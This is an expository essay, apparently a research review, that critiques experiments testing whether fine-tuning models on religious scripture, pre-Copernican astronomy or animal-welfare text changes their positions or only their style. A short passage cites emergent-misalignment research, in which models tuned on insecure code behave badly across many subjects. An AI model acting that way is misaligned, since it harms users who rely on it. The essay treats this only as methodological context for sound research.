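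The dilemmas have the opposite problem, because a religion and an ordinary chatbot may reach the same verdict for different reasons. In one dilemma, Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing an overpriced drug. Aquinas held that someone who takes what they need in an emergency is not stealing. A chatbot that weighs a life against a theft would probably also tell Heinz to take the drug, so only its reasons could distinguish its answer from one based on Aquinas.

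### Why the models agreed about the trolley

Random disturbance would also produce this pattern, so the results don't establish that the religions share a moral core and differ at the edges.

Suppose the untuned model chooses to divert the trolley with probability 0.95 and chooses stricter gun laws with probability 0.55, and that narrow training on any content shifts the log-odds of each answer up or down by 1. A shift against diverting the trolley lowers the log-odds from 2.94 to 1.94 and the probability from 0.95 to about 0.87, so the model still usually diverts it. The same shift against stricter gun laws lowers the log-odds from 0.20 to −0.80 and the probability from 0.55 to about 0.31, so the model's usual answer changes. Five adapters shifted in random directions would agree about the trolley and split over guns, even if they had learned nothing about either issue from their religions.

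Llama seems to start with a strong leaning towards intervening in the trolley problem. Dasdan and colleagues gave the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 8B 31 variants of the problem, each with one life against five. Some variants changed the means of diverting the trolley, and others changed the identities of the people. The model recommended intervening in 19, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. They kept only one answer to each variant, so a repeat might come out differently. An answer that five adapters share with the original model is weak evidence about the religions. Rabbis in the twentieth century disagreed about a very similar case, in which someone can deflect an arrow from a crowd towards one person.

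The adapters' lower consistency also makes their disagreements harder to interpret. Suppose two models prefer the same answer to a question with two options. If each gives that answer 88 per cent of the time, their replies will match 79 per cent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). If each gives it only 70 per cent of the time, their replies will match 58 per cent of the time. Since the adapters were less consistent than the untuned model, they would have disagreed more often even if every model had kept the same preferences. To show a real change of position, the differences between adapters for different religions have to be larger than the differences between repeated answers from a single adapter.

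Fine-tuning on religious texts may make a model less consistent, even though a believer with settled doctrine should waver less. One possible reason is that the texts of a large religion contain centuries of internal argument. Fine-tuning may also leave a model divided between the chatbot's usual answers and answers that reflect its new corpus, or it may make a small model less stable whatever the corpus.

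### What the missing controls would show

*Six Llamas* used only the untuned model as a control. This comparison shows that the models changed after training, but not whether religion caused the change. Testing that would require a secular control, such as an adapter trained on old conduct manuals and law codes. It would also require a shuffled control, which keeps the religious material but no longer represents a single religion, for example by mixing the five corpora in equal parts. If an adapter trained on the mixture differed from the untuned model as much as the Buddhist adapter did, the Buddhist adapter's change would not be specific to Buddhism.

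In *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) continued pre-training GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on one religious canon at a time. They then tested how well each resulting model recognised hate speech against religious groups. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of hateful messages a model catches with the share of messages it flags that are hateful.

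| Further training text | Overall | Against Buddhists | Against Christians | Against Hindus | Against Muslims | Against Jews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 36.3 | 53.3 | 54.5 |
| Bible | 62.4 | 38.9 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 61.8 | 64.4 |
| Quran | 56.9 | 36.1 | 38.3 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| Pali canon (Buddhist) | 54.4 | 36.4 | 38.0 | 37.7 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Vedas (Hindu) | 67.1 | 41.7 | 45.4 | 43.1 | 66.6 | 69.5 |
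| Tanakh (Jewish) | 59.9 | 36.3 | 46.2 | 36.9 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

Every canon raised the overall score, and Liu, Wu and colleagues conclude that spiritual content can help with such tasks. But if a model had picked up a religion's concerns from its canon, it should have improved most at recognising hatred of that religion. The model trained on the Quran came fourth of the five at recognising hatred of Muslims, behind the models trained on the Vedas, the Bible and the Tanakh. Only the model trained on the Vedas did best on the religion its canon came from, and it also did best on every other group in the table except Christians.

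The improvement therefore looks general. GPT-2 was not built to follow instructions, so the researchers showed it four worked examples and used another model to sort its replies into hate speech, no hate speech or unclear. Further training on almost any English prose might have made its replies easier to sort. A sixth model trained on a secular text such as Homer would have tested this. The researchers also did not test whether any of the models had come to agree with its canon.

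Secular controls are common in the neighbouring field of emergent misalignment, which studies models that behave badly across many subjects after narrow training, such as on insecure computer code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* compares three versions of four large models: untuned, tuned on insecure code, and tuned on matched control data. Each version answers a moral questionnaire while playing assigned characters, and the study measures how consistent each character's answers are. The same comparison would help interpret the 88.3 per cent in *Six Llamas*. If an adapter trained on cookery books also fell below that figure, the loss of consistency would not be specific to religious texts.

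### One adapter for each religion

Fine-tuning also involves chance. A number called the seed determines the order of the training examples and the adapter's random starting values, so two runs on the same corpus with different seeds give different models. *Six Llamas* has only one adapter for each religion, so it cannot separate the effect of the Buddhist corpus, for example, from the effect of a particular run.

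Tim Hwang's work on reinforcement learning gives an idea of how large that effect can be. According to the model card for Christian Machine Intelligence's *RLCF ICMI-018 LoRA Adapters* (2026), Hwang had Qwen3.5-27B write four answers to each of 150 moral prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reasoning in each answer from 0 to 5 on a single question, and training raised the probability of the answers with higher scores. Hwang used three versions of the question and trained five adapters with each, changing only the random seed. He then tested every adapter on 450 new scenarios from VirtueBench, a test of moral choice.

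When the question was whether the reasoning showed the imitation of Christ, the five runs changed accuracy by −2.00, +2.40, +3.72, +5.55 and +7.75 percentage points. The mean is 3.48 and the standard deviation 3.67. The 95 per cent confidence interval is the mean ± 2.78 × 3.67/√5, or about 4.6 points, which includes zero. With three runs and the same spread, the margin would be 4.30 × 3.67/√3, or about 9.1 points. A researcher who trained only one adapter could have reported a gain of nearly eight points or a loss of two.

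The spread isn't always so wide. When the question was whether the reasoning reflected the moral depth of Christian tradition, all five runs gained between 4.0 and 4.9 points. The training reliably produced this gain, but it isn't clear that Christianity caused it, because Hwang had no run that rewarded thoughtful reasoning without mentioning a religion.

In the run that lost two points, the average score Claude gave the model for imitating Christ rose by 0.247, about as much as in the more successful runs, while the model's choices became slightly worse. The fall was within the range of chance, but it still shows why a researcher should not use the way a model reasons as a substitute for what it chooses.

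### What the untuned model already does

Researchers should also compare a religious adapter with the untuned model given a passage of scripture in its prompt. *FaithfulBench* (2026) describes work by Hwang in which adding scripture to the prompt was enough to raise the VirtueBench scores of larger models, but not smaller ones. The added scripture also changed how a model played the Ultimatum Game when the model had room to deliberate. In this game, which is also among the 17 prompts that Dasdan and colleagues list, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. If a page of Luke in the prompt changes a model's offer as much as an adapter trained on a large collection of Christian texts does, the adapter may have only brought out Christian behavior that the untuned model could already produce.

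The comparison also does not start from a neutral point. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models for advice on converting between pairs of religions, in both directions. All of them favoured some religions and subtly discouraged conversion to others. If the untuned Llama already leans towards a religion, training on that religion's texts has less room to show an effect, and that adapter may seem to have learned less than the others.

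Untuned models also seldom mention religion when users ask about everyday ethics. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) reports a mean rating of 0.084 on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always), though the models mentioned religion more often on questions about grief. An adapter that only added "pray about it" to the untuned model's usual advice would therefore seem very different, even though the rest of the advice was the same.

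For the same reason, it matters who judges whether an answer fits a tradition's moral logic. A reader who knows the Buddhist adapter wrote an answer can find compassion and non-attachment in it, and would probably find Christian charity in the same answer if it were labeled Christian. A fair judge would have to know the religion well and read the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The judge could then try to match each answer to its source, as in the Dennett experiment, with the untuned model's answers included.

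The judge would also need to know which version of the religion to expect. "Christian texts" can include Augustine, Calvin and a modern prosperity preacher. Hutchinson points out in *Modeling the Sacred* that translators of religious texts were often trying to win converts. A corpus of such translations may present a religion as its missionaries wanted outsiders to see it, which may differ from how its own teachers explain its law.

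### Ninety statements about how a believer lives

Hugging Face developer AtakanTekparmak trained each adapter in *Weird-SFT Religious Behavioral-Attribute LoRA Adapters* on about 90 first-person statements about diet, dress, prayer times, money and conduct. None of them named the religion or stated a doctrine or value. An invented example in this style is "I don't cook between sunset on Friday and nightfall on Saturday." The design follows an earlier experiment in which training a model on old names for birds changed how it answered unrelated questions.

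The developer trained nine kinds of adapter, called arms, for Qwen3.5-4B, a model about half the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Each arm was trained with three seeds, making 27 adapters in total. Six arms covered particular branches of religions: Roman Catholic Christianity, Orthodox Judaism, Sunni Islam, Khalsa Sikhism, Vaishnava-leaning Hinduism and Theravada-leaning Buddhism. Naming the branch makes it much easier to say which positions a model that adopted the religion should hold. The other three arms were a combination of the religions, a secular control and a shuffled control.

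The developer then tested the adapters' values with several tests that don't require a judge. On the commonsense section of ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions, the average score was 0.050 higher for the Jewish arm and 0.042 higher for the Muslim arm than for the untuned model. Scores rose with all three seeds. The developer doesn't consider the result robust and recommends at least five seeds to confirm it. These were also the two best results among several arms, on one of several tests, so some gains of this size would appear by chance.

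Even a confirmed gain would be weak evidence that the model had adopted the religion's doctrine. Each commonsense question describes an act, often in the first person, and the model must judge whether most people would consider it clearly wrong. A higher score means that the model agreed with ordinary opinion more often. Most people see nothing wrong with switching on a lamp on a Saturday morning, but Orthodox Jewish law forbids it, so a model that had adopted that law would lose marks on such a question. The gain may also come from the form of the training text, since first-person accounts of daily life resemble the test sentences.

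The adapters changed much more in how they described themselves. In six of the seven religious arms, the model stopped saying that it was an AI and answered open questions about its outlook as a particular human believer, though the prompts did not name a religion. The training statements never said what these people believed, so the model must have drawn on what it learned in pre-training about who keeps such a diet and prays at such hours. This fits the conditioning view that Marks and colleagues discuss.

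The secular arm is essential for interpreting this result, because ninety statements about what "I" eat and wear could teach a model to speak as a human, whatever the human's faith. If the model in the secular arm also stopped identifying as an AI and talked about its commute and its lunch, then the first-person form caused that part of the change, and only the devoutness came from the religious habits. The project has the right controls, but the developer's published summary gives no scores for the secular or shuffled arms.

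The project also leaves open whether the believer it produced would hold the religion's positions on subjects outside the 90 statements. A good test would be to ask, "My father died last night and left no instructions. Should we bury him or cremate him?" Orthodox Judaism and Sunni Islam both forbid cremation, while Hindus and Sikhs usually cremate their dead. An adapter that had adopted only a believer's manner might offer condolences, mention prayer and leave the choice to the family. One that had adopted the positions should recommend burial in the Jewish and Muslim arms and cremation in the Hindu and Sikh arms, and the shuffled arm should show no such pattern. The experimenter would then instruct the model to answer as an AI assistant and ask again, to see whether it still takes the same position.

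*Six Llamas* and the habits project therefore measured different things. *Six Llamas* trained on doctrine and compared verdicts, but it had no secular control, so the differences cannot be attributed to doctrine. The habits project used very little text and no doctrine to change who the model spoke as, and it only weakly tested what that speaker believed. A model could also give a religion's verdicts while still describing itself as an AI, but neither project tested for that.

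### Training on the opinions of believers

A third experiment separates the effect of content from the effect of narrow training more cleanly than either project, though it uses survey answers instead of scripture. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys of Americans and kept the 104 on which the majorities of two religious groups chose different answers. They did the same for two political parties (200 questions) and two levels of education (156).

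They divided the questions for each comparison into two sets. They rewrote each question in the first set in 25 ways and attached the majority answer of one group or the other, and they kept the second set out of training. They built 11 versions of the corpus, in which the first group supplied from 0 to 100 per cent of the answers in steps of 10, and used them to train the base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

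The 11 versions contain the same questions in the same style and quantity. Only the answers differ, so any steady change in the models from one version to the next must come from the positions in the corpus. The version with equal shares works as a shuffled control. *Six Llamas* could have used the same design by mixing, say, Christian and Buddhist texts in steps, from all of one to all of the other.

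Liu, Xu and colleagues measured each model's leaning with an agreement score,

Agr = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the majority of the first group and of the second. A score of 0.5 means that it leans neither way. If a model matches the first group on 60 questions, the second on 20 and neither on 24, its score is 0.75. The score ignores the 24.

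On questions that training covered, a majority opinion in the corpus became a larger majority in the models' answers, for all three models and all three comparisons. This exaggeration mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, though they still leaned towards the group with more answers in the corpus.

The questions left out of training are more relevant here because they test whether a model applies a group's outlook to new topics. The models' answers to them moved in the same direction as the corpus, but less far. Most of the change came as the first group's share rose from 30 to 70 per cent, and beyond that the answers hardly changed. These figures average the religious, political and educational comparisons, so the effect for religion alone may be larger or smaller.

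This is better evidence than *Six Llamas* provides that positions in a training text can spread to questions the text doesn't include. But the new questions came from the same surveys as the old ones, and a group's answer on one issue can help a model predict its answer on another. Unlike training on scripture, this training also taught the models to reply with an option number, which the test required.

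The experiment also taught the models what members of a religion think, which can differ from what the religion teaches. Most American Catholics, for instance, see nothing wrong with contraception, which their church forbids. A model trained on their survey answers should therefore approve of contraception, unlike a model that had adopted the positions of the Catechism.

In a further test, Liu, Xu and colleagues used some of the trained Llama models as teachers for smaller models, a method called distillation. The smaller models picked up their teachers' leanings even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. So a model can pass on its opinions through text that doesn't state them.

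## A model trained on astronomy from before Copernicus

It is hard to judge whether a model has adopted a religion's position, partly because believers disagree about what the position is. Astronomy is simpler. Ptolemy and nearly all European astronomers for 1,400 years after him held the geocentric view that the Earth stands still at the centre of the universe. In 1543 Copernicus published the heliocentric view that the Earth turns on its axis and travels round the Sun. Most readers can tell which view a passage supports, whatever its style.

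De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, fine-tuned a language model on astronomical writing from before Copernicus and measured its explanatory frame separately from its position on whether the Earth moves. After tuning, premodern explanations of the sky appeared about twice as often in the model's output. The claim that the Earth moves largely disappeared, but the claim that it stands still seldom replaced it.

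### The corpus, the prompts and the labels

De Bernardis, an independent researcher, collected English translations of ancient and medieval works. They include Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, Plato's *Timaeus*, a medieval textbook by Johannes de Sacrobosco, and Ptolemy's *The Almagest*, the standard account of the geocentric system. Other works, such as Aquinas's *Summa*, are mainly theology or philosophy and mention the old cosmology in passing. He filtered out passages about Copernicus, Galileo or the Earth's orbit, because modern translators often discuss these in their notes.

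He then trained two rank-16 QLoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, the base model of the chatbot that Leyva tuned on Aquinas. He trained one for 500 steps and the other for 1,000. Each step used 16 passages of 512 tokens, so the longer run covered about 8 million tokens.

A base model continues text, so De Bernardis tested the model with 112 unfinished sentences in archaic English. One begins "When the wandering stars appear at times to go backward against the firmament". Mars, for example, sometimes seems to reverse its course for several weeks. In Ptolemy's system, Mars moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle, and the planet seems to reverse when the small circle carries it backwards. In the modern explanation, Mars seems to reverse when the Earth overtakes it, as a slower car seems to drift backwards to a driver passing it. Either explanation could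 complete the sentence, so the continuation shows which one the model uses.

Each version of the model wrote five continuations of every sentence, 560 in all, each up to 150 tokens (about 110 words) long. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then labelled them. It marked the frame as premodern if the text explained the sky with concepts like celestial spheres or epicycles, and as modern if it used orbits round the Sun. It marked the position as geocentric, heliocentric or ambiguous (discussing astronomy without clearly taking a side). Texts that only described the Earth as moving also counted as heliocentric.

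A text can combine a premodern frame with any position. When continuing a sentence about the Sun's yearly path through the zodiac, the tuned model once attributed the path to "the motion of the earth". Haiku labelled the position heliocentric, but labelled the frame premodern because the prose was old-fashioned.

| Share of continuations (per cent) | Untuned | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
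| Premodern frame | 30.9 | 64.5 | 65.4 |
| Geocentric | 8.2 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| Heliocentric | 21.4 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Geocentric, among those with a premodern frame | 24.3 | 22.7 | 23.5 |
| Heliocentric, among those with a premodern frame | 12.7 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Heliocentric, among those with a modern frame | 68.7 | 71.0 | 66.7 |

Nearly all of the change came in the first 500 steps. The untuned model took the geocentric position in 8.2 per cent of its continuations, so it could already write like a medieval astronomer.

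In another table, De Bernardis gives the untuned model's premodern rate as 35.2 per cent instead of 30.9. The lower figure fits his other numbers better because it is the average of the rates he gives for the four kinds of prompt. The higher figure would also put the geocentric rate at 8.6 per cent (24.3 per cent of 35.2), which is more than the model produced. With either figure, the premodern frame became about twice as common after fine-tuning.

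### How much of the change comes from the frame

De Bernardis argues that tuning made the model more geocentric only by making it use the premodern frame more often. His argument starts from an identity in probability:

P(geo) = P(geo | pre) · P(pre) + P(geo | not pre) · P(not pre).

Here P(pre) is the chance that a continuation has a premodern frame, and P(geo | pre) is the chance that it is geocentric if it does. Outside the premodern frame, at most about 1 per cent of continuations were geocentric, so the last term is small and

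P(geo) ≈ P(pre) × P(geo | pre).

For the untuned model, this gives 0.309 × 0.243, or 7.5 per cent, compared with a measured 8.2 per cent. For the model tuned for 1,000 steps, it gives 0.654 × 0.235, or 15.4 per cent, compared with a measured 15.9 per cent.

If only the frame rate had changed, the rate of geocentric answers would have been 0.654 × 0.243, or 15.9 per cent, which is as high as the rate the tuned model reached. If only the conditional rate had changed, it would have been 0.309 × 0.235, or 7.3 per cent, slightly below the rate before tuning. On these figures, the increased use of the premodern frame accounts for the whole rise in geocentric answers.

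An average can hide opposite changes, so it helps to repeat the comparison for each kind of prompt.

| Kind of prompt | Premodern frame, untuned → 1,000 steps | Geocentric | Heliocentric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 37.1 → 85.0 | 12.9 → 26.4 | 40.7 → 4.3 |
| Declarative | 44.3 → 79.2 | 15.0 → 21.4 | 6.4 → 2.9 |
| Questions | 38.5 → 90.0 | 5.7 → 14.3 | 38.6 → 3.6 |
| General | 3.6 → 7.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

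Dividing the geocentric rate by the premodern rate gives a rough conditional rate for each kind. It fell from 35 to 31 per cent for astronomy prompts and from 34 to 27 per cent for declarative ones, and for questions it stayed at about 15 per cent. In none of these three groups did the tuned model become clearly more likely to take the geocentric position once it was using the premodern frame. (The general prompts produced too few premodern answers to compare.)

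The labels do not guarantee this result, even though epicycles and celestial spheres belong to geocentric astronomy. If a premodern frame implied a geocentric position, the conditional rate would be close to 100 per cent, not 24. De Bernardis repeated the labelling with stricter definitions that no longer counted archaic style or general astronomical vocabulary as a premodern frame. The premodern rate then rose from about 23 to 56 per cent with tuning, while the conditional rate barely changed, from 32 to 33 per cent.

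His result fits the conditioning view of fine-tuning. Qwen's pre-training data almost certainly included text about medieval astronomy. Fine-tuning on medieval astronomers made the model write in their voice more often, and the text it wrote in that voice was about as likely as before to claim that the Earth stands still.

### The answers in which the Earth stopped moving

The heliocentric answers fit this account less well. Among continuations with a premodern frame, the heliocentric share fell from 12.7 per cent before tuning (about 22 of 173) to 2.2 per cent after (about 8 of 366). If tuning had changed only the frame, about 46 of the 366 would have been heliocentric.

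The published rates imply that about 25 per cent of the untuned model's continuations had a modern frame, compared with about 2 per cent of the tuned model's. By the same calculation as before, if the frame rates had changed but the share of heliocentric continuations within each frame had not, about 10 per cent of the tuned model's continuations would have been heliocentric (0.654 × 12.7 + 0.02 × 68.7). The measured figure was 2.7 per cent. So the change of frame can account for a fall in heliocentric continuations from 21 to 10 per cent. The remaining seven points came from a change in what the model asserted within a frame, which is a change of position in the ordinary sense.

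De Bernardis notes that ambiguous answers, rather than geocentric ones, replaced the heliocentric ones. The shift was largest on direct questions, which most call for a definite answer. On these, heliocentric answers fell from 38.6 to 3.6 per cent, but only 14.3 per cent of the tuned model's answers were geocentric.

He also describes the heliocentric rate within the modern frame as stable, but the evidence for that is weak. The model tuned for 1,000 steps gave about 15 heliocentric answers in all, so its rate of 66.7 per cent comes from at most about 22 modern-frame answers.

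The conditioning view may still explain the fall. Before tuning, a model that continues an archaic sentence about the planets may be imitating a medieval astronomer, or it may be imitating a Victorian populariser or a historical novelist, who both know that the Earth moves. Tuning on real medieval and ancient works would make the model less likely to imitate these later writers. Heliocentric answers would then disappear, and the model would imitate authors who often describe the heavens at length without mentioning whether the Earth moves. De Bernardis did not test this explanation.

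### Testing whether the changes are larger than chance

Because both models continued the same sentences, De Bernardis could pair their answers. He counted how many pairs changed in each direction and applied McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs that stayed the same and checks whether the others split evenly, as coin tosses would. If b pairs changed one way and c the other, the statistic with the usual small correction is

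(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

Between the untuned model and the one tuned for 1,000 steps, 19 pairs changed from heliocentric to geocentric and 2 changed the other way. The test statistic is 16²/21, or 12.2, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 2,000 trials. The frame changed far more often, with 141 pairs going from modern to premodern and 9 going the other way. The Earth's motion disappeared from the answer in 100 pairs and appeared in 30.

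McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but each prompt produces five pairs, and continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The 19 changes from heliocentric to geocentric could come from as few as four of the 112 prompts. The 141 changes of frame must come from at least 29, so that result is much less vulnerable to this problem.

De Bernardis avoided this problem in his work with a smaller model. For each prompt, he averaged all of a model's continuations into a single rate and took the difference between the models, which gave 112 differences. He then ran a permutation test, flipping the sign of each difference at random, repeating this 10,000 times, and counting how often the average was at least as large as the real one. The same test would have suited the Qwen results.

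### How often would Ptolemy himself take a side?

There is no obvious baseline for the 24 per cent figure. It may not be low for a model that has absorbed geocentric astronomy, because even a convinced geocentrist does not restate the doctrine in every 110 words. Most of the *Almagest* consists of geometry, observations and tables. If Haiku labelled excerpts of the same length from the corpus, it would probably label many as ambiguous, although their authors had no doubt that the Earth stands still.

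If 24 per cent of such excerpts were geocentric, the tuned model would take the geocentric position exactly as often as its training texts do, and a steady conditional rate would be no evidence that it had failed to learn their doctrine. If the figure were 60 per cent, the model would take that position much less often than the texts do. De Bernardis didn't label the corpus in this way, so we can't distinguish the two cases from his numbers.

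The geocentric label also covers at least one answer that is closer to reporting the view than to expressing it. De Bernardis prints a continuation by the untuned model in which the common people know only by hearsay that a great sphere turns round the Earth, "for this is the popular opinion". Haiku labelled it geocentric, though the passage attributes the view to other people. If many of the geocentric answers are like this, the model may express the position as its own less often than the 15.9 per cent suggests.

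The archaic prompts matter even more. De Bernardis wrote them that way because his smaller model knew mostly older English, and he reused them for Qwen so that he could compare the two models. He warns that the results describe behaviour after a prompt has called up a historical way of writing, and are not evidence that geocentrism would appear in response to arbitrary prompts. If someone asked the tuned model in modern English, "Why do we have seasons?", it might still give the textbook answer about the tilt of the Earth's axis as it goes round the Sun. The Dennett experiment has a similar limit because it used an interview format.

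The effect was also mostly limited to astronomy. De Bernardis describes a strong shift in register for every kind of prompt, but on general prompts the number of continuations using the premodern frame rose only from about 5 to 10 out of 140. This is unsurprising, since texts on other subjects rarely involve a theory of the heavens.

### A smaller model that learned to hedge

In the first phase of the study, De Bernardis asked whether a model might suggest heliocentrism by itself if the only astronomy in its training data was geocentric. He trained a model with 110 million parameters from scratch on 2,851 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. He left out books about astronomy or science and removed stray passages about modern astronomy from the rest. He then fine-tuned a copy on batches that were 80 per cent old astronomy and 20 per cent general text. Each model generated 1,680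 continuations, 15 for each of the 112 prompts.

After fine-tuning on the geocentric astronomers, the model hedged more, as they did, but gave fewer geocentric answers. These fell from 3.3 to 1.9 per cent, and mentions of a moving Earth fell from 8.3 to 5.7 per cent. Ambiguous answers rose from 41 to 55 per cent, and the share of continuations with at least one hedging phrase, such as "it would seem" or "according to", rose from 11.6 to 20.2 per cent.

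Part of the rise in ambiguous answers may only mean that the tuned model wrote about astronomy more often, since Haiku used that label only for text with astronomical content. Geocentric, ambiguous and heliocentric-leaning answers together made up about 49 per cent of continuations before tuning and 61 per cent after. Within that group, the ambiguous share rose less steeply than it did among all continuations, from roughly 83 to 90 per cent, and the geocentric share still fell, from about 7 to 3 per cent. The fall in geocentric answers is less certain than the rise in ambiguous ones. Its p-value in the permutation test was 0.014, above the stricter threshold of 0.01 usually used when testing five labels at once.

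The model was also very weak. Haiku rated about 94 per cent of its output only partly coherent. In one continuation about the seasons, it moved from Saturn's position in Leo to the claim that "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center". De Bernardis treats such sentences as recombined fragments, not as a discovery of heliocentrism. Some may come from modern text that his filter missed.

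That kind of leak is common in period corpora. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes an even smaller model, with 17.7 million parameters, trained only on 306 English texts of works composed before 1543. In a sample of the raw texts, about a quarter contained later vocabulary, almost all from nineteenth-century translators' prefaces and notes. Cleaning removed most but not all of it. The model reproduces the rhythm of old prose but loses track of its subject. One sentence, for example, puts the temple "in the place of the temple". The developer expects the model to say that the Earth is at the center of the cosmos but reports no test of this.

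### Why old treatises may teach manner before doctrine

The form of the old books may explain much of this. In a chapter on the Earth's position and motion, Aristotle goes through the opinions of other thinkers. He reports that the Pythagoreans put fire at the centre and thought the Earth was a star that causes night and day by circling it. Others held that the Earth floats on water, or rests on air like a lid. He argues against these views in that chapter, but gives his own full case only in the next one, which appears in *Selections from On the Heavens and Metaphysics*. There he concludes that the Earth "must be at the centre and immovable". Unless the filter removed the Pythagorean passage, training on the book also taught a model to describe a moving Earth.

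Ptolemy also writes that some people suppose the heavens stand still and the Earth turns once a day. He concedes that, as far as the stars are concerned, perhaps nothing would rule out this "simpler conjecture". He rejects it, arguing that if the Earth turned so fast, it would outrun the clouds, and nobody would ever see one move east. He considers the reply that the air turns with the Earth, and rejects that too.

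Scholastic writers regularly presented the views they rejected, as in the objections that open each article of Aquinas's *Summa*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Literary Forms of Medieval Philosophy*, the citation of authorities is the one formal feature that medieval philosophical texts of every period and religion share. The entry adds that Aquinas meant to give his students "not information so much as training in a certain way of thinking". Fine-tuning on the *Summa* may well teach a model a way of thinking more than information, too.

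Aquinas's article *Whether the trinity of the divine persons can be known by natural reason* shows how this could affect De Bernardis's measurements. Aquinas begins with "It would seem that" and takes about 400 words to reach his own answer, that reason alone can't establish the Trinity. A model that imitated the article perfectly but had to stop after 110 words would end partway through the opposing case. In the same article, Aquinas says that the theory of epicycles explains what we see in the sky, but that this doesn't prove the theory, because another one might explain it too.

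Training also tends to change a model's style more than its positions. Archaic vocabulary and sentence structure affect prediction errors throughout a passage, while whether the Earth moves affects only a few words, often none. Qwen could already describe what Ptolemy and Aristotle believed, so after a few lines of Ptolemy it probably gave a high probability to the Earth being at rest. The error on those words would then have been small, and training would have adjusted the model only slightly. Style left much more error to correct, because an untuned model predicts modern prose at the start of a passage.

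This suggests that a corpus of plain, repeated assertions might shift positions more than a corpus of disputations would, and that the Stoics would make a better test than the Scholastics. Seneca and Epictetus often state their conclusions outright and return to them many times. Researchers have studied how hedged training text affects moral positions in work on animal welfare.

De Bernardis compared his tuned models only with the untuned ones, so he could not separate the effect of geocentric doctrine from the effect of training on old astronomy in general. Copernicus's writings could supply a control. He still used epicycles and celestial spheres and wrote much like the astronomers he disagreed with, but he held that the Earth moves. An experimenter could train one adapter on Ptolemy and his followers and another on Copernicus and his early supporters, with similar amounts of text and translations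 of similar age. Both adapters should use the premodern frame more often. If both also stopped saying that the Earth moves, the old style would be responsible, because only one of the corpora denies it. If only the Ptolemaic adapter stopped, the doctrine would have had an effect. Questions in modern English about the seasons, eclipses and a spacecraft's route to Mars would then test whether the difference persists outside the old style.

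## Telling moral vocabulary from moral position: an experiment on animal welfare

A moral position is harder to tell apart from its style than a claim about whether the Earth moves, because moral positions tend to come with their own vocabulary. Critics of factory farming write "cruelty" and "suffering" more often than its defenders do, so a model that has only picked up those words can seem to share the critics' position. Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, made this mistake at first and then built a test that mostly avoids it.

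They wanted to advise animal advocates, whose articles often end up in training data, and concluded that advocates should assert a position rather than describe a scene. Brazilek works at Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a small research group that tries to make language models more considerate of animals. If the advice is right, it matters for philosophy too, because some schools teach mainly by assertion and others by working through objections.

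### The training passages

The corpus consists of 1,000 pairs of passages, with about 140 characters in each passage. Each pair covers one of 100 topics, such as slaughterhouse audits or laboratory animals, and its two passages differ in one of ten features of writing. One topic is an animal stuck in a ventilation shaft. In the pair that varies emotion words, one passage describes the animal as "trembling, frightened" and the other as "motionless". In the pair that varies moral vocabulary, one passage describes a "moral duty" to free trapped animals and calls neglecting them "cruelty", while the other describes a "protocol" for removing them because they increase "obstruction and contamination risk". The passages in this second pair differ in the reason for the rescue as well as in vocabulary.

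Brazilek and Dunn trained LoRA adapters for two small base models from 2024, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B. For each model and each of 10 features, they trained one adapter on the 100 passages that had the feature and another on the 100 that lacked it. They repeated this with five random seeds, for a total of 200 adapters. Each corpus was only about 14,000 characters long, and training went through it once. De Bernardis's longer run used roughly 2,000 times as much text.

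### The false alarm

Brazilek and Dunn first tried to trace the models' predictions back to individual training passages. The estimated effects shrank towards zero as they added data, and some of the largest changed sign, so they abandoned the approach.

They then measured perplexity, which is a way of expressing how well a model predicts a text. If the model gives the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

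perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log pₜ ).

Brazilek and Dunn tuned a model on each set of passages and measured its perplexity on questions about animal welfare. A perplexity of 10 means the model was on average as unsure as if it had been guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Eight of the ten features made no difference, but moral vocabulary and hedging (words such as "may" and "possibly") had strong effects. Moral language seemed to have moved the model towards the moral view.

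To check this, they rebuilt the pairs for those two features so that both passages in a pair contained nearly the same animal-welfare words. The differences in perplexity almost disappeared. In the original pairs, the passages with moral vocabulary contained more words like "cruelty". A model that has just trained on text containing "cruelty" assigns the word a higher probability wherever it appears next, even in an essay arguing that farmers are wrongly accused of cruelty.

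The same mistake would be easy to make with a philosophical school. A model tuned on Aquinas will get better at predicting Thomist writing, but also at predicting the objections Aquinas rejects, because both sides argue in terms of substance, form and act.

### Two answers with the same words

The repaired test has 50 questions about animals, each with two prewritten answers that use nearly the same animal-welfare words but reach different verdicts. The forum summary of *Assert, don't describe* includes three of these questions. One asks whether consumers should switch from caged to cage-free eggs. The first answer calls the suffering of caged hens "morally serious welfare harm" and concludes that cage-free is right. The second calls it "real welfare harm" but concludes that the costs outweigh the moral gains.

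The model doesn't write anything in this test. The program works out how probable the model finds each answer, using

score(answer) = (1/n) · Σ log p(wₜ | question, earlier words),

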